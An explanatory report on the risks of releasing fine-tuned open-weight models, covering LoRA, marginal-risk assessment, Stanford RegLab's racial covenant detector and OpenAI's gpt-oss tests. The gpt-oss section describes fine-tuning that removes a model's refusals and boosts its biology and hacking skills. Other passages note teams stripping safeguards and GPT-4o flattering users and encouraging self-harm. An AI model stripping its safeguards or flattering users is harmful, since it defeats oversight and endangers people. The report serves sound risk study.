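# Releasing fine-tuned open-weight models: marginal misuse risk, privacy and validation before reuse elsewhere

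## What fine-tuning and releasing open weights involve

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers learned during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Many developers fine-tune an existing open-weight model, called the base model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose.

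A team that has fine-tuned a model must decide whether to publish it. A common argument is that publishing adds no risk of misuse, because the base model is already public and anyone who means harm can download that instead. Whether this argument holds depends on accurately comparing the risk with and without the release.

### Weights, base models and LoRA

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The weights determine those probabilities. Setting them from scratch is expensive: Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million. A fine-tuner skips that stage. The team supplies pairs of texts, a prompt x and a desired answer y, and the training procedure adjusts the weights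 to raise the sum

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎),

which adds up, over the tokens of the answer, the log-probability the model gives to each one when it has seen the prompt and the answer so far. For a tool that reads property deeds, x could be the text of one page and y a "yes" or "no".

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. The new model takes up as much storage as the old one, and training needs far more memory than running the model does, because the software keeps extra quantities for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a matrix W₀ and learn only a correction to it, so that the model computes with

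W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. B begins as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model and departs from it only as training on the examples changes A and B.

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a model with about seven billion weights in 32 layers. Each layer contains a "query" matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B hold 32,768 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4% of the matrix they correct. Each layer also has a "value" matrix of 4,096 by 1,024, whose correction takes another 40,960 numbers. Correcting both matrices in all 32 layers means training 3,407,872 numbers, roughly one for every 2,000 weights in the model. At two bytes a number, the correction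 takes up about 7 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the base model.

Training so few numbers can still change a model a lot. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to train 4.7 million numbers for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The resulting model scored 73.4% on WikiSQL, a test of turning plain questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. In *LoRA Without Regret*, later published by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. A LoRA correction can also be as large as 700 million numbers when it has rank 256 and is applied to every matrix of an eight-billion-weight model.

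Small-scale fine-tuning is cheap and is enough for most specialised tools. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes a racial covenant detector that a Stanford team built by fine-tuning Mistral 7B with LoRA on a single graphics processor.

A team that used LoRA can publish only the correction, for others to add to their own copy of the base, or add it first and publish a complete model. The two are equivalent, since anyone with the base can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting BA. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats datasets, code and weights as distinct components, each of which a developer can open or keep closed, and lists the weights of a downstream adaptation separately from those of the base. A team can therefore release a fine-tuned model without releasing the data it was trained on, although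 someone may still be able to learn about the data from the weights.

### What publication permits, and why no one can undo it

NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists three consequences of making weights widely available. Outsiders can customise the model in ways the developer did not foresee, by fine-tuning it again, compressing it or merging it with other models. The developer can no longer control or monitor what users do. And users can run the model on their own machines. Running it locally is a large part of the appeal for a hospital or a records office, which can process confidential files without sending them to anyone, but it also means that nobody is monitoring users who intend harm.

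The developer of a closed model can reverse an update after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. It could take the files down, but it could not change or delete the copies people already had.

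Takedowns slow a model's spread, and they work best on large models, whose users tend to rent commercial data-centre hardware. A developer has much less control over a seven-billion-weight model, because a user can keep it on a local machine and share it privately. Developers can also bypass the usual platforms from the start. Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

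A developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a release can't be undone, which is a reason to proceed in stages when the risk is unclear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes intermediate options, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users only, and gives GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners examined that model first, broader access followed, and the full weights were released after the safety evaluations were complete. The framework is for models near the frontier of capability. A small team with a narrow tool will rarely need such an elaborate process, but its release is also irreversible.

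### What a licence can and cannot control

Most published models come with a licence, but many licences do not restrict what the model is used for. Mistral 7B, for example, carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source text that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such a licence leaves no legal room to ban particular uses, because it deliberately grants broad rights without conditions and a separate "acceptable use policy" conflicts with that grant. They found that, of the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face in January 2026, 61.4% used permissive open-source licences and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

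Some developers write restrictions on use into the licence, as in Meta's Llama licence and the "responsible AI licences" (RAIL). According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), RAIL licences cover 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face. It is doubtful that a court would enforce these restrictions. A software licence gets its force from copyright, and Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that model weights are probably functional artefacts that copyright does not protect. The restrictions would then depend on contract law, which requires some form of assent. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a site merely links to.

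Developers also often drop license restrictions when they reuse models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they removed restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases by relicensing under permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) documents a similar drift toward permissive licenses between base models and their fine-tuned descendants, and attributes it to pressures toward openness that outweigh developers' fear of legal enforcement.

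A licence sets out what the developer permits, and a company or public body with lawyers will usually comply. It can also require a fine-tuner to pass the base model's terms on to the next user, as Google's Gemma licence does. It has little effect on someone who intends harm, because they can ignore it without consequence and the developer cannot see them. Anyone deciding whether to release weights should therefore assume that the weights will reach people who have no intention of following the terms.

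### Marginal risk in six steps

If a developer can neither recall the weights nor police their use, the decision to release them depends on how much risk the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk, meaning the extent to which an open model increases the risk of intentional misuse beyond a baseline of what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. Their assessment method draws on threat modelling in computer security and has six steps, which an analyst repeats for each kind of misuse.

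1. Threat model. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that someone is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate treatment.
2. Existing risk. Establish how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. Existing defences. Set out what already stands in the way, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Evidence of added risk. Show what the open model contributes on top of that. The analyst can also compare against a closed model behind an online interface, but then has to examine how well that model's safeguards work instead of presuming that they do.
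5. Ease of defence. Ask whether new or adapted defences could absorb the addition. Open models may themselves help to build them.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. State what the analysis takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They add that this does not make the studies wrong, but means they do not, on their own, show that open models increase risk.

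They then worked through two cases, with opposite results. One was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first and patch what they found, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That judgement dates from February 2024 and assumed the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved, so it needs redoing for later models.

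The other case was sexualised imagery of real people made without their consent. This harm also predates open models. People used Photoshop for it, and a single Telegram bot produced over 100,000 such images of women. But open image models added considerable marginal risk, because users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and technical defences looked weak.

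The imagery case weakens the argument that a public base model makes its derivatives harmless. The base image models were already public, but the release of fine-tuned versions let non-experts do in minutes what had previously taken skill. Tse and colleagues describe the same route for open-weight models in general. A professional team strips out the safeguards and republishes the model, and ordinary users who could not have done that work download and run it. Public access to the base model does not rule out added risk in such cases, because most people could not have produced the derivative from it. It is therefore useful to ask what the fine-tuning added, and whether someone who wanted to misuse the model would have had trouble adding it alone.

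The framework is, by its own description, "not a complete framework for making release decisions", because it offers no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk and does not count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. A team could complete all six steps, find a small added risk and still not know whether to publish. Other acknowledged limits are that the framework covers only risks someone has already thought of and cannot make developers and platforms coordinate, even where it shows that they should.

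Any comparison against what already exists has a further difficulty, because each release becomes part of the baseline for later ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a substantial increase in total risk. A long series of releases could produce such an increase even if each one passed the comparison.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) brought the idea of marginal risk into US policy, after President Biden asked for advice on whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and additional to what weights that had already been released made possible. The last requirement is close to the fine-tuner's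 argument, but NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

NTIA found the evidence insufficient to determine whether open weights should be restricted. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict them "at this time", to monitor the risks and to keep the option of restricting them later. These findings apply only loosely to small fine-tuned models. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* notes that the report excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and therefore anything built on Mistral 7B. Small models are not necessarily safe, however. *Policy Approaches* notes that people use open models well below that threshold to make child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

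### Whether the tool works somewhere else

Checking whether a published tool works well for its next user is a separate task that requires a few measures of its own. An invented example illustrates them.

Suppose a county has 1,000 deeds, and 50 of them contain a clause that officials want to find. The clause's prevalence, the share of all deeds that contain it, is 5%. A tool flags 60 deeds, and 45 of them contain the clause. Its precision, the share of flagged deeds that contain the clause, is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Its recall, the share of deeds with the clause that it flagged, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. It missed five deeds with the clause and wrongly flagged 15 of the 950 without it, a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%.

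A second county downloads the tool. It also has 1,000 deeds, but only 10 contain the clause. If the tool performs as before on each kind of deed, it finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1.6% of the other 990, or about 16. Staff then have 25 flagged deeds, of which 9 contain the clause. Recall is still 90%, but precision has dropped from 75% to 36%, only because the clause is rarer.

If the second county's lawyers also used different phrases, or its scans are fainter, the tool might find only 6 of the 10, which would reduce recall to 60% and precision to 27%. Both differences between the counties are forms of distribution shift, where the records a model is used on differ from those it was trained on.

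Real differences in prevalence can be much wider than this. In the covenant project, 78.6% of the pages the team labelled for training and testing contained a racial covenant, because the team had sought out such pages. County staff who read 89,000 pages of deeds by hand found roughly 400 covenants, or about one for every 220 pages. Precision measured on the first set of pages is a poor predictor of precision on the second.

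Releasing a fine-tuned model raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether publication will harm anyone, which the publisher has to answer before release because published files can't be recalled. This question covers both misuse of the model and harm to people whose records were used in fine-tuning. The argument that the base model is already public doesn't address the risk to those people, because the base model wasn't trained on their records. The second question is whether the tool works in another county or hospital. Only the adopter can answer it, through local validation, which means testing the tool on labelled records from the place where it will be used before relying on it there. A tool can be safe to publish and still work poorly elsewhere. For example, the deed-reading tool above may be entirely safe to publish, but a clerk in the second county who acted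 on its flags without reading them would wrongly strike text from 16 deeds.

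## The racial covenant detector and the decision to release it

A racial covenant is a clause in a property deed that bars people of certain races from buying, renting or living on the land. Developers and homeowners across the United States used such clauses widely in the first half of the twentieth century, especially after the Supreme Court struck down zoning by race in 1917. A 1940 deed from Santa Clara County, California, bars anyone "not of the Caucasian Race" from occupying the property except as a servant. The covenants "run with the land", meaning they apply to later owners as well as the original buyer. The Court made them unenforceable in 1948 and the Fair Housing Act made them illegal in 1968, but the words stayed in the deeds, and buyers still come across them.

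California used to leave removing racial covenants to homeowners, who could ask the county to modify a deed, but few did. In 2021 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1466 (AB 1466), which gave the job to all 58 counties. Under *§ 12956.3* of the California Government Code (2021), each county recorder, the official who keeps the deeds, must find the unlawful covenants and record a new copy of each affected deed with the offending words blacked out. A county lawyer must approve every redaction. The recorder must also keep the unredacted original for public reference but isn't liable for missing a covenant or redacting a lawful clause by mistake.

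Santa Clara County has 24 million property records, which run to 84 million pages. At a page a minute, reading them would take 1.4 million hours, or 700 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year, and cost $22.4 million at the minimum wage. Los Angeles County signed a seven-year contract with a technology firm that may cost as much as $8.6 million, according to StateScoop's *AI solved 'nearly impossible' task of finding racial covenants*. Sacramento County, with about 23 million documents, planned to search them with text-recognition and redaction software it already had, according to the Sacramento County Clerk/Recorder's *Restrictive Covenant Program Implementation Plan*. In *Racist language may still lurk in your property documents*, Guzman-Lopez (2026) reported in October that California's counties had not finished the work.

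### From a scanned page to a county lawyer

Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) began working with Santa Clara County on the problem in October 2022. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026, describes the result. The county supplied scans of 7.2 million pages recorded between 1865 and 1980. The team set aside deeds from before 1902 because they were handwritten and no available software could read them reliably. It also avoided records from after 1980, which contain Social Security information, to keep that information out of the training data.

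Software called docTR first turns each scanned page into text. Old scans are full of smudges, and a program may read "Caucasian" as "Causasan", so the quality of this step affects everything after it. The preprint reports that replacing Tesseract, a popular free program, with docTR raised the finished detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.986 to 0.997.

To build a training set for the detector, the team began with 3,000 pages that contained words strongly associated with racial covenants, and a data-labelling company marked the covenants in them. The team then trained early versions of the model, checked every page the models flagged and a sample of the rest, and added the corrected labels to the training set. It also collected pages from counties in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania to cover other styles of deed. The team used 80% of the resulting 3,801 labelled pages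 to fine-tune Mistral 7B with LoRA and kept the rest for testing.

According to its model card, RegLab's *mistral-rrc* (2024), the model is instructed to check whether a page contains a clause restricting who can live on, own or occupy a property because of race, ethnicity, national origin or religion. It answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it copies out the passage as it appears in the scanned text, and then again with the spelling corrected.

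The team also calculates how confident the model is in each answer. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a raw score. If w_yes and w_no are the scores for "yes" and "no", then

confidence = exp(w_yes) / (exp(w_yes) + exp(w_no)).

The team accepts a "yes" only when this figure is at least 75%, so w_yes must exceed w_no by at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

County staff need to see the clause on the original page, but the model sometimes changes a few characters when it copies a passage. The software therefore slides a window along the page's text to find the stretch that shares the most three-letter sequences with the model's version, then draws a box around that stretch on the scan. A separate step uses references to old survey maps to estimate the property's location.

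The recorder's staff then review the flagged deeds and send them to the County Counsel, the county's legal office, which approves or rejects each redaction. Owners can also submit their own deeds, as Los Gatos' *Santa Clara County Restrictive Covenant Modification Program* explains, so some deeds the model misses can still be corrected.

### Accuracy

The team tested five methods on 739 pages that it had kept out of training. Two were an ordinary keyword search and a "fuzzy" search that also accepts near matches, to catch misread words. Two more used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI, one with instructions alone and the other with two worked examples added. The fifth was the fine-tuned Mistral model.

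| Method | Precision | Recall | Covenant pages missed (of about 560) | Other pages wrongly flagged (of about 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.913 | 0.971 | 16 | 52 |
| Fuzzy keyword search | 0.992 | 0.898 | 57 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | 0.993 | 0.771 | 128 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two examples | 0.926 | 0.961 | 22 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 3 | 0 |

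The precision and recall figures come from *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*. The page counts are estimates based on the error rates it reports.

Keyword search already finds nearly all the covenants, but it raises many false alarms because "white" may be a surname or a street name. These add work because a lawyer has to review everything the recorder sends over. The fuzzy search cuts the false-alarm rate from 28.9% to 2.2% but misses more covenants. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab, told StateScoop that even 2.2% would create a lot of extra work across a county's records. At that rate, 7.2 million pages would produce about 158,000 false alarms, although this is probably an overestimate because the test included pages chosen for being difficult.

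The team ran the fine-tuned model on the county's whole collection, and the model identified about 8,600 deeds with racial covenants, recorded between 1907 and 1974. The team checked a random sample of 200 flagged results and found two mistakes, a precision of 99% (95% confidence interval 96.4% to 99.7%). Lawyers have confirmed more than 5,200 of the covenants. There is no equivalent figure for recall, because the sample included only flagged results.

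It is unclear how the detector would compare with today's general models, because no one appears to have published a test of one on this task. The team did this work in mid-2024 and left GPT-4 out of the accuracy test because running it on the full collection would have cost too much. A current model might do as well as the fine-tuned one without any training on deeds, which would make the release less valuable but no more dangerous.

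*Augmenting Human-Centered Racial Covenant Detection and Georeferencing with Plug-and-Play NLP Pipelines* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), the closest later work, tests a different specialised model, a fine-tuned ModernBERT, which labels words instead of writing text. The model is meant to reduce the number of irrelevant deeds that volunteers have to read for Mapping Prejudice, a University of Minnesota project that has mapped more than 75,000 properties with racial covenants with the help of over 12,000 volunteers. Its precision for whole documents was 93%, compared with 59% for the project's fuzzy search, and its recall was 89%. For every 100 deeds with a covenant that it sent to volunteers, the fuzzy search also sent about 69 without one, while the new model would send about 7.

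These results are not directly comparable with RegLab's because Pyo and colleagues used deeds from Minnesota and Wisconsin and measured recall only against covenants that the fuzzy search had already found. The results do show that false alarms can be cut without a large language model.

### Cost

| Method, for 7.2 million pages | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person reading | 13.6 years | $1,927,185 |
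| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.98 days | $65,998 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.98 days | $18,768 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 7.25 days | $356 |

The $356 reported in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* covers running the language model but not the text recognition, which took another 294 hours on four A100 graphics processors. If the $356 paid for one processor running for 7.25 days, the rate was about $2 an hour, and text recognition would add roughly $2,400. GPT-3.5 would need the same text, so with this step added to both, the fine-tuned model costs about 13% as much as GPT-3.5, rather than the reported 2%. The total is still tiny next to the cost of reading the pages by hand, though it excludes the researchers' time and the labelling.

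The preprint has lower figures because it covers 5.2 million pages, compared with 7.2 million in the journal version. The preprint reports a cost of $258 and about 7,500 deeds with covenants, and estimates that one in four properties in the county had a covenant in 1950, which the journal version raises to one in three. The accuracy results are the same in both. The journal version also repeats the preprint's claim that the system saved 86,500 hours of reading, but reading 7.2 million pages at a page a minute would take 120,000 hours.

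### What the ethical statement claims

RegLab released the model on 17 October 2024. In an ethical statement at the end of the preprint, it explains why it considered the release safe and makes four claims relevant to the decision.

One reason given for releasing the model is that doing so "does not pose any marginal risk (since Mistral is already an open model)". Another is that the benefits are substantial. The model lets counties focus their limited staff time on deeds that probably contain covenants, so redaction happens sooner and fewer buyers have to sign deeds with offensive clauses. It also makes a systematic history of housing discrimination possible.

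The statement also claims that the release creates no additional privacy risk. The team used loss masking so that the model was not trained to produce the text of the input deeds, and checked that the covenant passages it was trained to produce contained no private information. The statement advises anyone using the model in another jurisdiction to validate it there first.

The evidence for these claims varies. The savings in time and money are well documented. It is plausible that removing covenants reduces stigma, as the team argues, but the team did not measure this. The only support for the claim about marginal risk is the few words in brackets, which do not establish it without further assumptions.

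### The argument with its premises filled in

Spelled out, the argument needs something like the following premises.

1. Anyone who wants to cause harm with the fine-tuned model could cause the same harm with the base model, without much more effort.
2. The base model will remain available, because nobody can recall it.
3. The data used for fine-tuning add no hazard of their own.
4. The task the model has learned is harmless, even if the model makes it easier.

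If all four are true, releasing the model adds little or no risk.

**Harm with the base model.** This premise is mostly true for general misuse, such as requests for violent or criminal advice. Mistral 7B had few safeguards for a fine-tuner to remove. When the model came out in 2023, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* that it would explain how to restore segregation-era discrimination against Black people and gave detailed instructions for some violent crimes. Mistral AI's *Model weights* describes the company's open models as "not tuned for safety", so that users can choose their own moderation.

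Training on about 3,000 pages of property deeds is unlikely to have made the model better at helping with crime. But RegLab's published tests cover only work on deeds, and narrow fine-tuning has changed how some other models answer unrelated questions.

The premise is harder to defend for the task itself, since fine-tuning was meant to make the model better at finding covenants. The team did not publish results for Mistral 7B before fine-tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But the relevant baseline also includes older tools, and a keyword search found 97.1% of the covenants in the test. Someone who wanted to find covenants for a bad purpose could already find most of them, though with more false alarms.

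The most secure premise is that the base model is available. Mistral released it through a torrent, as it later did with Mixtral 8x7b, and 404 Media judged it essentially impossible to delete. If Mistral could have withdrawn the original, fine-tuned versions would matter more, because complete models like the one RegLab published, with 7.24 billion weights, would have kept most of the original's abilities in circulation.

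RegLab was careful to leave the records most likely to contain Social Security information out of the training data. The Santa Clara deeds in its test set all date from before the 1940s, and an adult who signed one would now be over 100. The deeds from other states cover a wider range of years, though, and could name people who are still alive.

Deeds are public records, but California counties charge for copies, and the team estimated that buying all 7.2 million pages might have cost more than $20 million. A model that revealed the contents of deeds would therefore make some public information easier to obtain.

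Loss masking is the main protection against this, and the later discussion of clinical models considers how well it works. RegLab describes the protection in two different ways. The ethical statement refers to masking the loss on the input text, which leaves names in the training data but does not train the model to produce them. The RegLab model card refers to "masking private information in the training data", which suggests that someone removed the names. A team copying RegLab's approach would need to know which description is right. Either way, the hazard from old property deeds is small.

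Suppose instead that another team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on deeds from after 1980 to extract names and Social Security numbers. Its model would be dangerous to release because of the training data and the task, even though that team could also say, correctly, that Mistral was already open and that nobody could recall it.

### Whether a covenant finder could be misused

RegLab's own account of why covenants matter gives some reason to doubt the remaining premise, that finding them is harmless. RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a man in Richmond, Virginia, who refused in 2002 to sell his home to an African American woman, using the racial covenant on it as an excuse even though it had no legal force. The legal scholars Richard Brooks and Carol Rose argue more generally that covenants still had an effect after 1948 because they signalled what kind of community a neighbourhood was.

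A person who wanted to discriminate could use the detector to list covenants across an area. A seller or landlord could then cite them, or someone could publish the list to tell certain buyers that they were unwelcome. But this person would first need the deeds in bulk, which are expensive in California. Mapping Prejudice also already publishes its covenant data, and RegLab has published an interactive map. Both are far more convenient for this purpose than a language model, so releasing the weights adds very little risk.

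Someone could also adapt the detector to search for something else, such as property owners with surnames common in a particular ethnic group. RegLab's weights would save them some work, because the model is already trained to read badly scanned deeds. But they would still have to write new instructions or label new examples. They could do the same with the base model at little cost.

Careless use is more likely than malicious use. A records office might redact everything the model flags without reading it. In Santa Clara a lawyer would catch most mistakes, and the county would still have the original if one got through. Those protections come from AB 1466, which does not apply in other states. An assessment of marginal misuse risk could leave out this kind of harm because it is not misuse in the usual sense, but releasing the model could still lead to it.

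RegLab was right that the added risk of misuse is very small, because the deeds are old, the task is narrow, keyword search already works fairly well and the results are mostly public. Mistral's openness also supports the release, but a team with more sensitive data or a more harmful task could not rely on it.

### Carol Rose's objection

Some people object to the project's purpose. Carol Rose opposes removing covenants from property records in bulk because doing so would destroy the evidence of what happened. In a 2020 talk she compared it to "Stalin pushing a button and saying 'delete Bukharin'". Bukharin was a Bolshevik leader whom Stalin executed and wrote out of official history.

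The RegLab team replies in the preprint that this criticism is "entirely apt" for proposals that only redact, but AB 1466 requires counties to keep the unredacted records. The team adds that its project has made the history more visible by mapping covenants across the county. It found that ten developers appear responsible for about a third of them, which would have been very hard to learn by buying deeds one at a time. The team also thinks Rose would agree, since she praised mapping projects in the same talk and said that they depend on the records surviving.

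This is a good answer for Santa Clara County because the county must keep the originals, but other places may not have that requirement. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* reports that Connecticut considered an archive of redacted covenants but dropped the idea after the State Librarian testified that it would be expensive. A government without such an archive could use RegLab's model to find covenants and then delete them. The cost of searching has discouraged mass redaction until now, and a free detector removes much of that cost whether or not the government intends to preserve anything.

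The release could contribute to harm in this way, but the added risk is limited because a government determined to remove covenants could find most of them by keyword. RegLab could reduce the risk further by having its software save an unredacted copy of every flagged page by default, though a user could turn this off.

Pyo and colleagues explain that Mapping Prejudice has rejected calls to replace its volunteers with AI, partly because reading the deeds changes how people understand their own communities and moves them to push for reform. The RegLab team accepts that automation loses some of this, but responds that many counties do not have thousands of volunteers and that people can engage with the results in other ways, such as by exploring the map. No one has to choose between volunteers and automation, since a volunteer project could use the released model to decide which deeds people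 should read.

### Weights, code or a hosted service

Even a small risk needs a benefit to justify it, and the benefit of releasing the weights depends on the alternatives. RegLab could have published only the code, or kept the model on its own computers and let counties send in their deeds.

RegLab released the weights under the MIT licence, which is permissive, like Mistral 7B's. This lets a county keep its records in-house and avoid much of the lengthy procurement process for AI services, and no vendor can later withdraw the model. RegLab has packaged the whole pipeline in a form it believes an ordinary IT professional can run, and tested the software on a computer with a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. San Francisco, Yolo County and researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, have since worked with RegLab to use the system.

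The model makes the search much cheaper but does little to reduce the cost of obtaining usable scans or of legal review. A county must have digital scans that it can process in bulk, and some have only paper or microfiche, or keep their scans in a vendor's system that does not allow bulk processing. In California, lawyers must still review every redaction.

Publishing only the code would have removed any chance of the weights revealing training records. But each county would then have had to label thousands of pages and train its own model, which takes expertise that small counties are least likely to have. RegLab might not have been able to help by sharing its labelled pages, because Santa Clara County kept ownership of its records. Each county would at least have ended up with labelled local deeds, which it could also have used to test the model. Withholding the weights would have done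 little to hinder a capable person with bad intentions, who could have fine-tuned Mistral 7B with the published code.

A hosted service would have let RegLab refuse suspicious users, require evidence of legal review and correct faults for everyone at once. But counties would have had to send their records to an outside organisation, which RegLab wanted to avoid, and a university lab would have had to maintain the service for years. Others can still host the released model. The company Featherless lists it on its platform, on a page called *mistral-rrc* (2023), so a user without suitable hardware may be able to run it there.

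RegLab could also have asked users to register before downloading the weights. This would not have stopped a determined person from passing on a copy, but it would have given RegLab a list of people to contact about problems.

Publishing the weights was the best choice for this model because the risk was low and in-house use mattered a great deal to the counties it was meant for. But RegLab gave up the ability to correct mistakes in other people's copies. It had already found that the model sometimes flagged "fair housing" clauses, which prohibit racial discrimination, as racial covenants in deeds from the 1960s and 1970s. More than 90% of the false alarms from those decades had a confidence below 75%, so the team's threshold removed them. However, the example code on the RegLab model card reads only the model's yes or no and does not calculate the confidence, so a county that copied it would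 not filter out these false alarms.

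## gpt-oss: measuring what fine-tuning can add to an open model

RegLab argued that its covenant detector added no risk by pointing to a model that was already public. OpenAI could not make this argument for gpt-oss, published in August 2025, because it was a new base model. To learn what other people might turn the model into, OpenAI did the harmful fine-tuning itself before releasing the weights.

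The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests. Developers of open models had usually tested how reliably the released version refuses. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that a determined attacker will train the refusals away, which anyone with the weights can do.

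### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's own training software. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to maximize the biology skills of one version, which could use a web browser, and the hacking skills of another.

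They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 tests whether gpt-oss is dangerous in absolute terms. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level for biology in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is rated "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model weaker than o3 should therefore be below that level too. The comparison with the open-weight models tests how much releasing gpt-oss adds to what is already openly available.

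### What the tests found

The biology tests measure knowledge and troubleshooting skills that someone making a biological weapon would need, mostly through harmless laboratory questions.

| Biology test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower | About equal |
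| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

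The expert scores come from the model card and the study, and the comparisons mainly from Wallace and colleagues.

Fine-tuning made the most visible difference to the written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. The fine-tuned model still fell short of expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had added training for that skill.

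SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Fine-tuning for hacking achieved much less. The team used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into software to find a hidden string of text. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model came within three percentage points of o3, but its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without help.

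They explain that the original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or abandoning a promising approach, and training it on hacking did not fix these problems.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither fine-tuned version reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available, but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

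### How firm the conclusion is

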